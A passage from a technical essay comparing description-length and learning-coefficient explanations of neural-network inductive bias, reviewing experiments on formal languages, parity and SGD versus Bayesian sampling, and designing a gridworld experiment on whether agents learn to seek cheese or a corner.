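In the experiments on brackets, mazes and regression, researchers used the ordinary training objective and observed which solution the network learned. Other experiments add description length to the objective. If ordinary training already favours short descriptions, adding it should change little. Researchers have mostly tried this on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by an exact rule, because they can build a perfect network by hand and compare it with the trained one.

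### A perfect network that training does not find

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, used strings of a's followed by equally many b's. Their network was a small LSTM, which reads a string one symbol at a time, keeps a running memory and predicts the next symbol. They built an LSTM by hand that is correct for strings of any length. It adds one to a counter for every a, subtracts one for every b, and predicts the end of the string when the counter returns to zero.

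They then trained networks of the same architecture by gradient descent with 3,360 combinations of settings. Some runs used L1 regularization, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, and others used L2, a penalty on the sum of their squares. No training string had more than 21 a's. The best network, chosen by its loss on held-out strings, was correct on strings with up to 72 a's, but at 73 it began to predict the end of the string one b too early. Over strings with up to 1,500 a's, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

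| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| with L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| with L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| with description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Lower scores are better. Each figure is the lowest score in a small region around the network, and the L1 and L2 rows use the weakest penalty tried. Only description length ranks the perfect network first. L1 and L2 penalize it heavily because it uses weights of 127 and −127 to hold its internal gates fully open or shut. The description-length code, which Abudy and colleagues also use, encodes a weight as a sign, a numerator and a denominator, and a whole number with b binary digits takes 2b + 1 bits. The weight 127 therefore takes 19 bits, while 0.02234 takes 57.

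Ordinary training produces weights that are long fractions, so this code penalizes almost any trained network, whatever it computes. Lan and colleagues also scored a grid of networks on a plane through the hand-built one, and the hand-built network had the best description-length score. But a step in a random direction turns weights like 1 and 127 into long fractions, so the code almost guarantees that result.

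The tie in prediction loss is more informative. The two networks are nearly equivalent on the training strings but differ on longer ones. "As many b's as a's" is a short rule, and describing a counter that drifts takes longer because the description must specify the drift. Rule length therefore predicts that training will produce the exact counter, but the best of 3,360 runs did not learn it. This counts against the prediction, unless gradient descent could not reach the exact counter.

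### Starting the search from a perfect network

Abudy and colleagues included a perfect solution in the search from the start, so the search didn't have to find it. Abudy (2025) explains in *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks* that a good objective should keep a perfect solution or improve on it, while a poor one may discard it.

Their networks are free-form graphs of units, each with its own activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. The code length changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimize it. They used a genetic algorithm instead:

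1. Fill a population with 499 random networks and one perfect network.
2. Draw two networks at random and score each by the bits it needs for 500 training strings plus the penalty.
3. Copy the better one with a random change to a weight, unit, connection or activation, and let the copy replace the worse one.
4. Repeat for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours, in 500 populations that occasionally exchange networks.

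For each of the six tasks, the table gives the winning network's length in bits and, in brackets, the percentage by which its loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum.

| Task | Perfect network | Description length | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal runs of a's and b's | 139 | 139 (0.1) | 460 (0.2) | 600 (11.4) |
| equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241 (0.0) | 366 (0.1) | 602 (3.2) |
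| nested brackets, one type | 113 | 113 (0.1) | 753 (7.5) | 1,140 (10.7) |
| nested brackets, two types | 579 | 327 (2.0) | 1,629 (16.1) | 2,248 (21.3) |
| nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) | 967 | 431 (−0.4) | 1,268 (1.0) | 1,200 (1.4) |
| a fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0) | 1,215 (12.6) | 1,330 (21.0) |

Under L1 and L2 regularization, the search always replaced the perfect network with one that fitted accidents of the sample. In the first task, the network selected under L1 encoded the training strings in 34 fewer bits than the perfect network, but took 321 more bits to describe. A stronger L1 penalty would not have helped, because this network also had a smaller sum of absolute weights (5.46 against 7). Small weights can contain a lot of information. Abudy gives the extreme example that the digits after the decimal point of a single weight could store the whole of *War and Peace*.

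The description-length objective did not always keep a perfect solution either. For two types of bracket, it selected a 327-bit network that is slightly wrong, although the 490-bit network mentioned earlier is perfect. The 327-bit network needed only about 9 bits more than a perfect one to encode the 500 training strings, so its total description length is much shorter. If those extra bits grew in proportion to the data, the perfect network would have the shorter total beyond about 9,300 strings. In the English task, the selected network gave zero probability to some symbols that can occur.

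L1 and L2 did poorly in large part because networks could add units. When Abudy and colleagues allowed changes only to weights and biases, the networks selected under L1 and L2 for the three simplest tasks stayed within 1.2% of the optimum. On the task with two types of bracket, the L2 network was still 11.2% above the optimum. They report one random seed for each combination of task and penalty, so small differences may be due to chance.

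These results show that the network with the shortest description under this encoding does not score best on the usual objectives. They are less informative about the inductive bias of ordinary training, because a genetic algorithm doesn't follow gradients and may have quite different tendencies from SGD.

### What gradient descent does to the perfect weights

Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent starting from perfect weights, on the three tasks for which they had a suitable network. They could not include description length as an objective, so they compared only L1, L2 and no penalty. The growth from 148 to 4,876 bits described earlier comes from this experiment, and results on the other tasks were similar. For equal runs of a's and b's, the weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524 without a penalty, 5,854 with L1 and 5,610 with L2.

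The network itself hardly changed. Without a penalty, the sum of its absolute weights rose from 56.9 to 57.9, its training loss fell by 3 bits out of 1,532, and its test loss rose by about 0.1%. The extra 5,250 bits record the exact position of the weights within what is probably the same low-loss neighbourhood. Any theory based on volume predicts this drift, because the exact fractions are a single point, which has no volume. If the two networks share a neighbourhood, they count as one solution when we compare learning coefficients, even though one takes twenty times as many bits to write down.

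Even the claim that the trained network has a long description depends on the code. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* uses a prequential code, in which the sender and receiver share the starting weights and the training procedure. The sender transmits the labels in blocks and encodes each block with the network trained on the earlier ones. The receiver can repeat the training, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the final weights. The model's description length is the regret, the number of bits by which this message exceeds the length of the labels encoded with the final network. In image classifiers, the regret's correlations with the gap between training and test error were above 0.9.

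For a network that starts out perfect, the regret should be small, because even its first predictions are nearly as good as its last. Sending the 274-bit starting weights as well would probably bring the total to around 300 bits, compared with 5,524 bits for the fractions. So gradient descent doesn't preserve short fractions, but that doesn't mean it has moved to a more complex rule.

### Description-length objectives for transformers

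Abudy and colleagues did not test transformers, but *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* provides a theory and a first experiment for them. It proves that, as a transformer's time and memory grow, there are objectives whose minimum compresses any dataset as well as the best two-part code based on programs, up to a constant. The proof constructs a transformer that runs a Turing machine and stores the machine's program in its weights, so a short program gives a network with a short description.

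The researchers also constructed a version of the objective that gradient descent can optimize. Each weight becomes a probability distribution instead of a number, and the number of bits needed to encode it depends on how far that distribution departs from a prior shared by many weights. The prior is a mixture of several bell curves, so weights need fewer bits if they cluster around a few values. They also need fewer bits if they can remain uncertain without harming the predictions. This second saving favors much the same tolerance to noise that lowers λ, so even successful optimization of this objective would not select for short rules alone.

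They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. They trained on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits and tested on strings of 21 to 40 digits.

| Starting weights | Objective | Network (bits) | Training labels (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | prediction loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| random | description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
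| hand-built | description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks classified the training strings perfectly. When training began from a random start, adding description length to the objective raised accuracy on longer strings by only four points. This run barely tested the objective, because the optimizer ended with a network whose description was more than 3,000 times as long as that of a known network. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training already favoured short descriptions, which the reasoning at the start of this section might otherwise suggest. Plain SGD did worse than Adam, the optimizer used for the table, and fitted even the training labels poorly.

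The same thing happened in a tiny network that copies four binary digits. The hand-built solution took 99 bits in total, compared with 337 for the best result from a random start. In that result, the mixture had collapsed into a single bell curve, so the objective no longer rewarded clustering the weights around separate values.

A theorem from 2026 seems to support ordinary weight decay after all. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step. The smallest weight norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to a fixed power, such as 2) that suffices to compute a function f is, for complex functions, proportional to

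K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Each nonzero weight can store only a few bits in its value, but its position among the possible connections stores roughly log₂ K(f) more. A network with few nonzero weights therefore has a short description, and a short program fits into few nonzero weights. So with a weight decay penalty of the right strength, the global optimum compresses almost as well as the best program-based two-part code.

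This is compatible with the failures of L2 above. Abudy and colleagues allowed arbitrary fractions, and their networks are only a few hundred bits long, whereas the theorem is about the limit of very complex functions. The theorem also covers only the global optimum, which the parity experiment suggests gradient descent may miss by a wide margin.

The theorem also does not turn a prior over weights into a prior over programs. If we draw each weight independently, then as the network grows, either almost no networks have a small norm or almost none ever produce output. The network with the smallest norm may have a short description and still occupy very little of weight space, and the learning coefficient depends on how much it occupies.

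### The measurement that would complete the test

The formal-language results count against the prediction that ordinary training finds the shortest network or the shortest rule, but they don't yet support the learning-coefficient prediction, because nobody has reported LLCs for any of these networks. Estimating the LLCs of a perfect and an approximate network on the same data would help show whether the results support it.

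The best pair to compare is the hand-built LSTM and the best trained one, because they share an architecture, make different predictions on long strings and have losses that agree to three decimal places. Their total losses over the 950 training strings therefore differ by at most about 5 nats. A gap of 0.8 in λ would outweigh that difference in the free energy formula.

If the perfect network has the higher λ, the two theories' predictions conflict, as a separating experiment requires, and training found the solution that the learning coefficient favours. If it has the lower λ, both theories predict the perfect network, and both predictions are wrong. A lower λ is quite possible, because a gate held open by a weight of 127 stays open if the weight falls to 100, so the sampler would count many of the hand-built network's weights as free.

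Those large weights also complicate the comparison. Under a standard normal prior, a single weight of 127 incurs a penalty of about 8,000 nats, far more than any plausible difference in λ log n at this sample size. The experimenter should first shrink the large weights as far as the training loss allows, even if the counter then fails on extremely long strings.

Neither network is likely to be at a minimum of the loss. Lan and colleagues stopped training their best network early, and the hand-built one matches the true probabilities instead of the sample frequencies. Both would need the extra training recommended earlier, on the same larger sample. They would then need to be tested on long strings to check that neither has changed its rule.

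## Checking whether the training procedure, not simplicity, decided

A network can learn the simpler of two rules for a reason unrelated to simplicity, such as gradient descent reaching that rule first. Both theories describe an ideal learner that weighs all solutions against each other. Gradient descent follows one path from random starting weights and may never come near the solution the ideal learner would favour. An experimenter therefore needs to know how closely ordinary training resembles the ideal, and how to recognise when it doesn't.

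### Skalse's criticism and Murfet's replies

Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't determine which functions a network tends to learn. For a Bayesian learner, that depends on its prior over weights and its parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights. The theory's main theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and maps, so they don't establish whether the functions with low λ are also simple in the ordinary sense.

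Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the single data point f(1) = 1. Skalse says x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the weights around it have more freedom to change, and that the model will therefore be biased toward a complex function over a simple one.

The example doesn't work as stated. With that one data point, the loss depends only on f(1), which always changes with θ₁, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. If the data cover enough values of x to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ whether its value is zero or one, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. The multiplicity even slightly favours the constant (11 against 7). But the general point still holds, because the lookup table from Lau and colleagues has a long description and a very low λ.

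Murfet was unsure about the ranking in the example but accepted the general point. Murfet replied that Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify a program from scratch, while λ measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right, so the two can differ. Murfet added that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with more weights than data can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Skalse answered that the second point was exactly the criticism.

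Murfet also agreed that some popular accounts had misled readers about the second question, and that the limit of infinite data may not suit real training. Skalse conceded that the polynomial model was pathological and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. Skalse also expected the theory to help explain sudden changes during training.

Skalse and Murfet disagreed about how closely gradient descent resembles Bayesian sampling. Skalse sees no serious problem in treating them as equivalent, because experiments find the two similar and Skalse's own explanation of generalisation relies on that similarity. Murfet suspected a larger gap. Another commenter pointed out that networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise the table. Skalse replied that memorising has some posterior weight too, and asked whether networks memorise more or less often than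 the posterior predicts. Experiments on learned goals should likewise check whether training produces each goal as often as the posterior predicts.

### Does gradient descent sample the posterior?

Under some conditions, SGD would sample from the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares SGD with Langevin dynamics, the process behind the LLC sampler. The two match if the noise from small batches is equally strong in every direction, doesn't change during training and has the right overall strength, but real gradient noise varies with direction. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) argues that real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior, because even exact Langevin sampling would take unrealistically long and SGD departs from the posterior at small scales. The departure at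 small scales is a particular problem for the learning coefficient, which concerns small tolerances.

A weaker claim is that SGD finds each *function* about as often as one would by sampling weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit the training data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported early evidence for this with two variants of SGD, along with some possible divergences. The best-known test is in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, including Skalse. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, and stopped when it classified them all correctly. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. They trained the network a million times with SGD and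 drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

SGD and posterior sampling had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions accounted for 90% of each, and the two methods' frequencies for these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

That is impressive when probabilities range over dozens of orders of magnitude, but much less useful for two goals whose predicted odds are 32 to one, let alone the 2.2 to one of the bracket rules. The agreement also weakened when the posterior favoured particular functions less strongly. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the shared functions still covered 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Their explanation is that a function with vastly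 more volume is also reached from more starting points, whereas other influences can determine which of several functions with similar volume is learned. This is a problem for a separating experiment, which needs two rules of fairly similar complexity.

Later tests sampled real networks of finite width. The simplest method, "guess and check", draws random weights until a network happens to fit the training data. Chiang and colleagues had reported that such networks generalise about as well as trained ones. Peleg and Hein traced this similarity to the earlier study's large starting weights in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). They collected 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while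 guess and check hardly changed. Large weights make a network very confident as soon as it fits the data, so the gradients shrink and training almost stops.

The result also depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks in which every weight is 1 or −1, so that the researchers could estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy on handwritten digits for their basic network, which has about 76,000 weights.

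| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, the gap narrowed for all three of their architectures and both datasets. Pakman and colleagues suggest that this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with a study by Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and found that typical solutions often generalise as well as SGD's. But some narrowing is expected as both methods improve. In the table, the random network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the other dataset, images of clothing, this ratio fell.

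How well guess and check generalises also depends on the architecture. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studied matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network. It proved that guess and check gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better than weights drawn without using the data. Gradient descent still generalises in such cases. The paper also proved that, for linear networks with a suitable prior, guess and check becomes perfect as depth increases. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) also found that depth helped. In a small network separating two-dimensional spirals, the solutions with the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with depth.

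Even when training finds the rule that most of the volume follows, it may find an unusual version of that rule. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares two sets of networks that had learned modular arithmetic, one sampled by volume and the other trained with the optimizer AdamW. After memorising new, noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, but the trained ones fell to about 75%. The LLC measured on a trained network may therefore not be the lowest its rule allows.

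### Parity: a short rule that transformers learn badly

Python can test whether a binary string has an odd number of ones (parity) in 14 characters (`s.count('1')%2`). Testing whether most of the digits are ones (majority) takes 21 (`s.count('1')>len(s)/2`). Yet transformers learn majority well and have persistent trouble with parity.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this by sensitivity, the average number of digits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone. For strings of 30 digits, sensitivity is 30 for parity and about 4 for majority. A transformer's attention tends to average over the string, so one digit out of n has an effect of about 1/n. For every digit to affect the answer, the network has to magnify tiny differences, which also magnifies small changes to its weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for a sufficiently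 wide transformer that computes parity, even a tiny random change to the weights produces a squared error of about 1 on very long strings, which is no better than always answering halfway between the two labels.

They then trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 digits. The loss around the parity solutions grew steeper as the strings got longer. For majority and two other insensitive functions, the loss was orders of magnitude less steep, and its steepness changed little with length. The steepness for parity nearly disappeared when a transformer wrote down the running parity after each digit, even with about 300 digits, because each step then depends on only two bits.

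Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, construct transformers whose steepness they can bound from above. Their bound on the error for parity grows linearly with length if the network writes out its steps and exponentially if it doesn't. The bound applies to an idealised learner that selects for small weights and gentle slopes, so it leaves open whether gradient descent can find the solution.

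The other explanation is that the search is hard. Suppose the label is the parity of an unknown subset of 30 positions. There are about a billion subsets, but 40 random examples identify the right one at least 99.9% of the time, and *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out that solving linear equations recovers it efficiently. But gradient descent needs signs of partial progress, and parity gives almost none. Any two different subsets give the same parity on exactly half of all strings, so a guess that is wrong about one position does no better than chance. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes that the difficulty rises with the number of relevant positions, which researchers have proved for certain forms of gradient descent. According to *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026), longer inputs make the gradient from combinations of many positions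 indistinguishable from noise in transformers.

Writing out the steps doesn't separate the explanations, because it both makes the function less sensitive and provides signs of progress. A staged curriculum comes closer to separating them, since the final task is the same as in direct training and only the path differs. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a transformer first learns parity with the intermediate results written out. Training then replaces them with blanks, stage by stage, until the network computes them internally. However, this transformer has a built-in function suited to the parity of two bits, so the result may not carry over to standard transformers.

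A rough calculation also suggests that the search is responsible. A network that only guesses loses ln 2, or 0.69 nats (one bit), per string. Suppose parity's λ is higher by 1,000 and its steep minimum adds another 10,000 nats to its free energy. Parity would still have the lower free energy after about 29,000 strings. By rule length, the 14 characters (112 bits) are offset after 112 strings. On these figures, neither kind of simplicity plausibly explains why a network would still be guessing after 100,000 strings.

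Steepness better explains failures on strings longer than those in training, where even a tiny error in the weights makes the answer wrong. It probably also makes a solution harder to find by shrinking the region of weights that solves the task. But Hahn and Rofin's networks could stay at a parity solution once they had found it. In 39 successful runs with 25 digits, the steepness jumped just as the loss fell to zero, then declined but remained substantial.

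The difficulty of parity also depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks, which read one digit at a time, learn it easily. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a different architecture, trained on 16-digit inputs, was perfectly accurate on inputs of up to a million digits.

Parity doesn't support the description-length theory. Its defenders can say that gradient descent couldn't reach the short rule, but then they need an account of the search before they can predict what a network learns. Defenders of the learning-coefficient theory can say that volume depends on the architecture and that sensitive functions occupy little volume in transformers. They can't claim that parity has a high λ, because Hahn and Rofin measured steepness, which can reduce the volume without changing λ.

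One of Hahn and Rofin's experiments does involve training-equivalent solutions. They labelled all 1,024 strings of ten binary digits with a random function and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The transformers filled in the remaining labels with a less sensitive function than the original. New transformers trained on the filled-in function also had less steep minima than ones trained on the original, even when steepness was measured only on the original training strings. This fits a preference for volume. But a smoother function is probably easier to compress than a random one, so a preference for shorter rules could also explain the result. Hahn and Rofin say their theorem concerns the shape of the loss and doesn't cover the dynamics of training.

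### Sampling the posterior in a small model

The most direct control is to find out what the ideal learner would do. For a very small training set, guess and check is enough. A random labelling matches 16 yes-or-no labels once in 65,536 tries, but 32 labels only once in four billion. (Networks fit structured data more often than that.) For larger sets, Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which an experimenter could adapt to two rules A and B as follows:

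1. Flip a few of the network's weights at random.
2. Record how many training examples the new network gets right, and on what share of the distinguishing test inputs it follows A.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this exceeds 1. Here g is the current estimate of how many networks have a given pair of scores.
4. Multiply g for the current pair by a factor greater than 1, which pushes the walk towards pairs it has visited less.
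5. When the visits are spread evenly, reduce the factor, and repeat until it is almost 1.

g then gives the odds of A over B among the networks that fit all the training examples. Pakman and colleagues' runs with 300 or 600 images each took 274 to 645 hours.

If most of the sampled networks follow A and most of the trained ones follow B, the training path determined which rule they learned. If the frequencies agree, an explanation based on volume remains possible. The count includes every region where a rule occurs, whereas an LLC from one network describes only the region around that network. This matters because, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes, a kind of solution can dominate by having many small minima.

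This method can't test the learning coefficient, because weights restricted to 1 and −1 have no continuous neighbourhood and therefore no λ. To test it, the experimenter has to sample continuous weights from the actual posterior at several values of n, with the starting distribution as the prior. Chains that start at A and at B must arrive at the same odds, or the result still depends on where the sampler started.

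### Changing the path and keeping the solutions

The optimizer, learning rate, batch size and starting weights affect the route through weight space, but they don't change the length of a rule or the λ of a solution. If most networks switch from A to B when only these settings change, the training path determined which one they learned. Depth and weight decay, which shifted the bracket networks, are unsuitable for this control because they change the model or the objective.

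The training procedure can affect results substantially. When Mingard and colleagues trained with the optimizer Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. Experiments should also test a wide range of scales for the starting weights, because this scale affected Peleg and Hein's comparison.

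Even if a preference survives all these changes, simplicity may not be the cause, because every gradient method may share the same bias. At high learning rates, the optimizer can't settle in a steep minimum, so it could cause a shift towards the flatter rule even if the posterior doesn't favor that rule.

### Starting at each solution and following checkpoints

In the next control, the experimenter trains some networks to follow A and others to follow B, using examples that distinguish the two rules where necessary, and then continues training all of them on only the ambiguous data. If both groups keep their rules, the final rule depends on the starting point, and the training path probably explains the original result. If the B networks switch to A while the A networks stay, A can't have succeeded only because training found it faster. Ungrokking is a precedent, because networks in that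 case abandoned a general rule they had already learned.

When a network fits the training data perfectly, the gradient is close to zero, and the network may stay at B for that reason alone. The experimenter should therefore vary the amount of gradient noise and check that a few distinguishing examples that count against B are enough to move the network away from B within the same number of steps. If they aren't, the test is too weak to show a preference.

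To see which rule the network learned first, the experimenter saves copies of it during training, called checkpoints, and records each one's training loss and the share of test inputs on which it follows A. The experimenter can also train separate networks on data that fit only A or only B and count the steps each rule needs. If the network always fits the ambiguous data with the faster rule first and then keeps following that rule, learning speed explains the outcome without simplicity. If the network switches from B to A when B already fits the data equally well, that would count against this explanation.

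When the faster rule is also the simpler one, checkpoints can't show whether simplicity or the order of discovery decided the outcome, so the experimenter has to change the order. Adding some distinguishing examples early in training can give the slower rule a head start. The experimenter then removes them and trains for much longer on the original ambiguous data. If the network keeps the slower rule, and the check with distinguishing examples shows that it could have switched, the order of discovery decided which rule it learned.

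## Design of an experiment that would decide

To find out which kind of simplicity matters, an experimenter has to change one measure while holding the other fixed. Nobody has reported running the design proposed below. It uses the gridworld of Elliott and colleagues, with the cheese always in the top-left corner during the main part of training. The outcome is the share of trained agents that seek the cheese when it is somewhere else.

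### Four groups of agents

The LLC gap is the LLC of a cheese-seeker minus that of a corner-seeker, and the rule-length gap is the length in bits of the cheese-seeker's rule minus that of the corner-seeker's. The experiment has four groups: one with neither gap changed, one with only the LLC gap changed, one with only the rule-length gap changed, and one with both changed. The experimenter uses a pilot study to set the share of cheese-seekers in the first group at about 31%, so that the share can rise or fall in the other groups.

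| | LLC gap unchanged | LLC gap shifted in favour of the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Short cheese rule | both theories: 31%, by construction | learning coefficient: above 31%; rule length: 31% |
| Long cheese rule | learning coefficient: 31%; rule length: below 1% | learning coefficient: above 31%; rule length: below 1% |

In the last group the theories predict changes in opposite directions. Four results would count against both theories:

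- The share falls when only the LLC gap shifts in favour of the cheese.
- The share rises when only the cheese rule gets longer.
- Neither change has any effect, although the groups are large enough to show one.
- Both changes have the expected effect. Each theory is then incomplete, because each predicts that one of the two changes does nothing.

### Changing where the mouse starts

Neither goal refers to the mouse's starting square, so moving the start doesn't change either goal's description length. Pursuing either goal also remains optimal as long as the cheese is in the corner. But moving the start changes which squares the agent visits, and therefore which weights affect its regret. Elliott and colleagues suggest that changing the starting conditions could steer training towards desired policies, but they leave this for future work.

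The starts should not also make the task easier or harder. One way to ensure this is to draw a distance d between 1 and 10 at random and then choose the square in one of two ways:

- Wide starts: any of the d + 1 squares that are d moves from the corner.
- Edge starts: only the two of those squares that lie on the top row or the left column.

Wide starts allow 65 possible squares and edge starts allow 20. In both cases, an optimal agent averages 5.5 moves and earns the same return. Starting only on the top row would not work, because "always move left" would then be optimal too.

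With edge starts, a good agent never enters the 45 inner squares, so its behaviour there hardly matters. If cheese-seekers need more of their weights for those squares than corner-seekers do, edge starts will lower the cheese-seekers' LLC by more. This is a guess that only measurement can settle. If the gap between the two LLCs moves the other way, the experimenter can make edge starts the reference and wide starts the change.

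No edge square is more than 5.5 times as likely under edge starts as under wide starts, so a network's regret under edge starts is at most 5.5 times its regret under wide starts. For a network that is optimal under both, the true λ therefore can't be higher under edge starts than under wide starts. If the estimate is clearly higher under edge starts, the increase comes from steepness or sampling error instead of λ.

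### Changing the length of the cheese rule

For the second change, the cheese needs a description that can be short or long. Suppose there are four objects: a red cross, a red ring, a blue cross and a blue ring. Two of them count as cheese, and one of these is always in the corner. The other two are decoys, which appear elsewhere and have no effect.

- Short rule: the red objects are cheese ("red").
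- Long rule: the red cross and the blue ring are cheese ("red and cross, or blue and ring").

In a language of eight symbols at 3 bits each, these descriptions take 3 and 21 bits. If one of the eight symbols means "if and only if", the long rule can be written as "red if and only if cross", which takes 9 bits. Even this 6-bit difference divides the long rule's odds by 64, which would reduce a share of 31% to 0.7%.

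Keeping the LLC gap fixed is harder, but giving each object its own input channel does it exactly. Swapping the channels of the two rings then turns the short-rule game into the long-rule game, so the LLCs are identical. But if the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, training is identical too, and the share of cheese-seekers can't change. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a similar symmetry between red and blue to avoid training redundant agents. So we can tell without training any agents that a rule length counted in colours and shapes would fail here. A supporter of description length could fairly reply that this network's input doesn't include colours or shapes, so the language used to measure rule length shouldn't mention them.

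A more informative version has one channel for each colour and each shape, so the network receives the features the language names. The long rule will probably have a higher LLC here. The experimenter then has to search for starting squares that restore the LLC gap to its original value, and for others that shift it by the same amount as in the short-rule groups. If no such squares exist, this half of the experiment can't be run with these objects. That failure would be worth reporting because it would suggest that the two measures are hard to separate in practice.

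### Measuring the LLCs first

The experimenter should measure the LLC gaps before training any of the agents that will test the theories.

1. Train 50 networks on levels with the cheese on random squares and a reward for reaching it. Train another 50 on the same levels with the reward in the corner instead. This gives clear examples of both policies.
2. Continue training all 100 with the cheese in the corner and wide starts, until their regret is close to zero. By the bound above, it will then be close to zero with edge starts as well.
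3. Move the cheese and check that each network still follows its original goal. Rescale the final scores so that all the networks are equally confident.
4. Estimate every network's LLC with both kinds of start, using the same sampler settings. Comparing each network with itself removes much of the variation between networks.
5. Test the sampled networks with the cheese moved, and record how many still follow the original goal.
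6. Repeat these steps for the long rule.

Elliott and colleagues warn of another sampler failure, which is worse with regret than with loss. Regret has a maximum, so the sampled networks can become as bad as a generic policy, and the estimate then carries little information about the original network.

The measurements will take a lot of compute. With the settings in the November revision (five chains of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 levels per step), one estimate uses 144 million levels, about 15 times the number of episodes in 1,000 training steps. The measurements will also be imprecise. If the LLCs vary as much as they did on corner levels in the earlier version of that paper, the gap will have a standard error of about 22, even with 50 networks of each kind. If the change in the gap is less than twice its own standard error, the experimenter should look for better starting squares before continuing.

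The next step is to publish the predictions, which should include the size of the effect as well as its direction. The free energy formula implies that a shift of δ in the gap multiplies the odds by n^δ. After 10 million episodes, a shift of 1 would multiply the odds by 10 million, whereas a rise from 31% to 50% requires a factor of only 2.2, or a shift of 0.05. The experiment could therefore confirm the predicted direction and still refute the formula if the size is wrong.

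### Training and testing new agents

If the cheese is in the corner from the beginning, nearly every agent will probably learn to go to the corner, as in earlier experiments. The share of cheese-seekers would then be close to zero in every group, and neither theory could be tested. New agents therefore need a short first stage with the cheese on random squares. The experimenter ends this stage when an agent reaches a set return, the same for all groups and too low to require mastery of the task. Stopping after a fixed time would put the long-rule groups at a disadvantage, because the long rule is probably slower to learn. In the main stage, the cheese is always in the corner and each group has its own starting squares.

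The first stage could affect the result. Brown and Young found that what agents learned to value in one stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. All agents in the short-rule groups go through the same first stage, so it can't by itself explain a difference between wide and edge starts. But one kind of start might preserve the first stage's effects better than the other, so the experimenter should include the test from the previous section that continues training from each policy.

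For the final test, the mouse starts on each of the 20 edge squares, which every agent in the short-rule groups has seen. (The long-rule groups should include these squares among their starts.) For each start, the cheese goes on each square off the mouse's direct route to the corner in turn, so a corner-seeker can't reach it by accident. The test covers all 2,290 combinations, with decoys placed as in training. An agent counts as a cheese-seeker if it reaches the cheese in at least 90% of them, and as a corner-seeker if it reaches the corner in at least 90%. Any other agent counts as "mixed or neither".

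That third category matters because one network can follow a mixture of goals, as in the earlier maze experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mapped how an agent's return varied with the position of the cheese, and a similar map would help reveal mixed cases.

### How many agents each group needs

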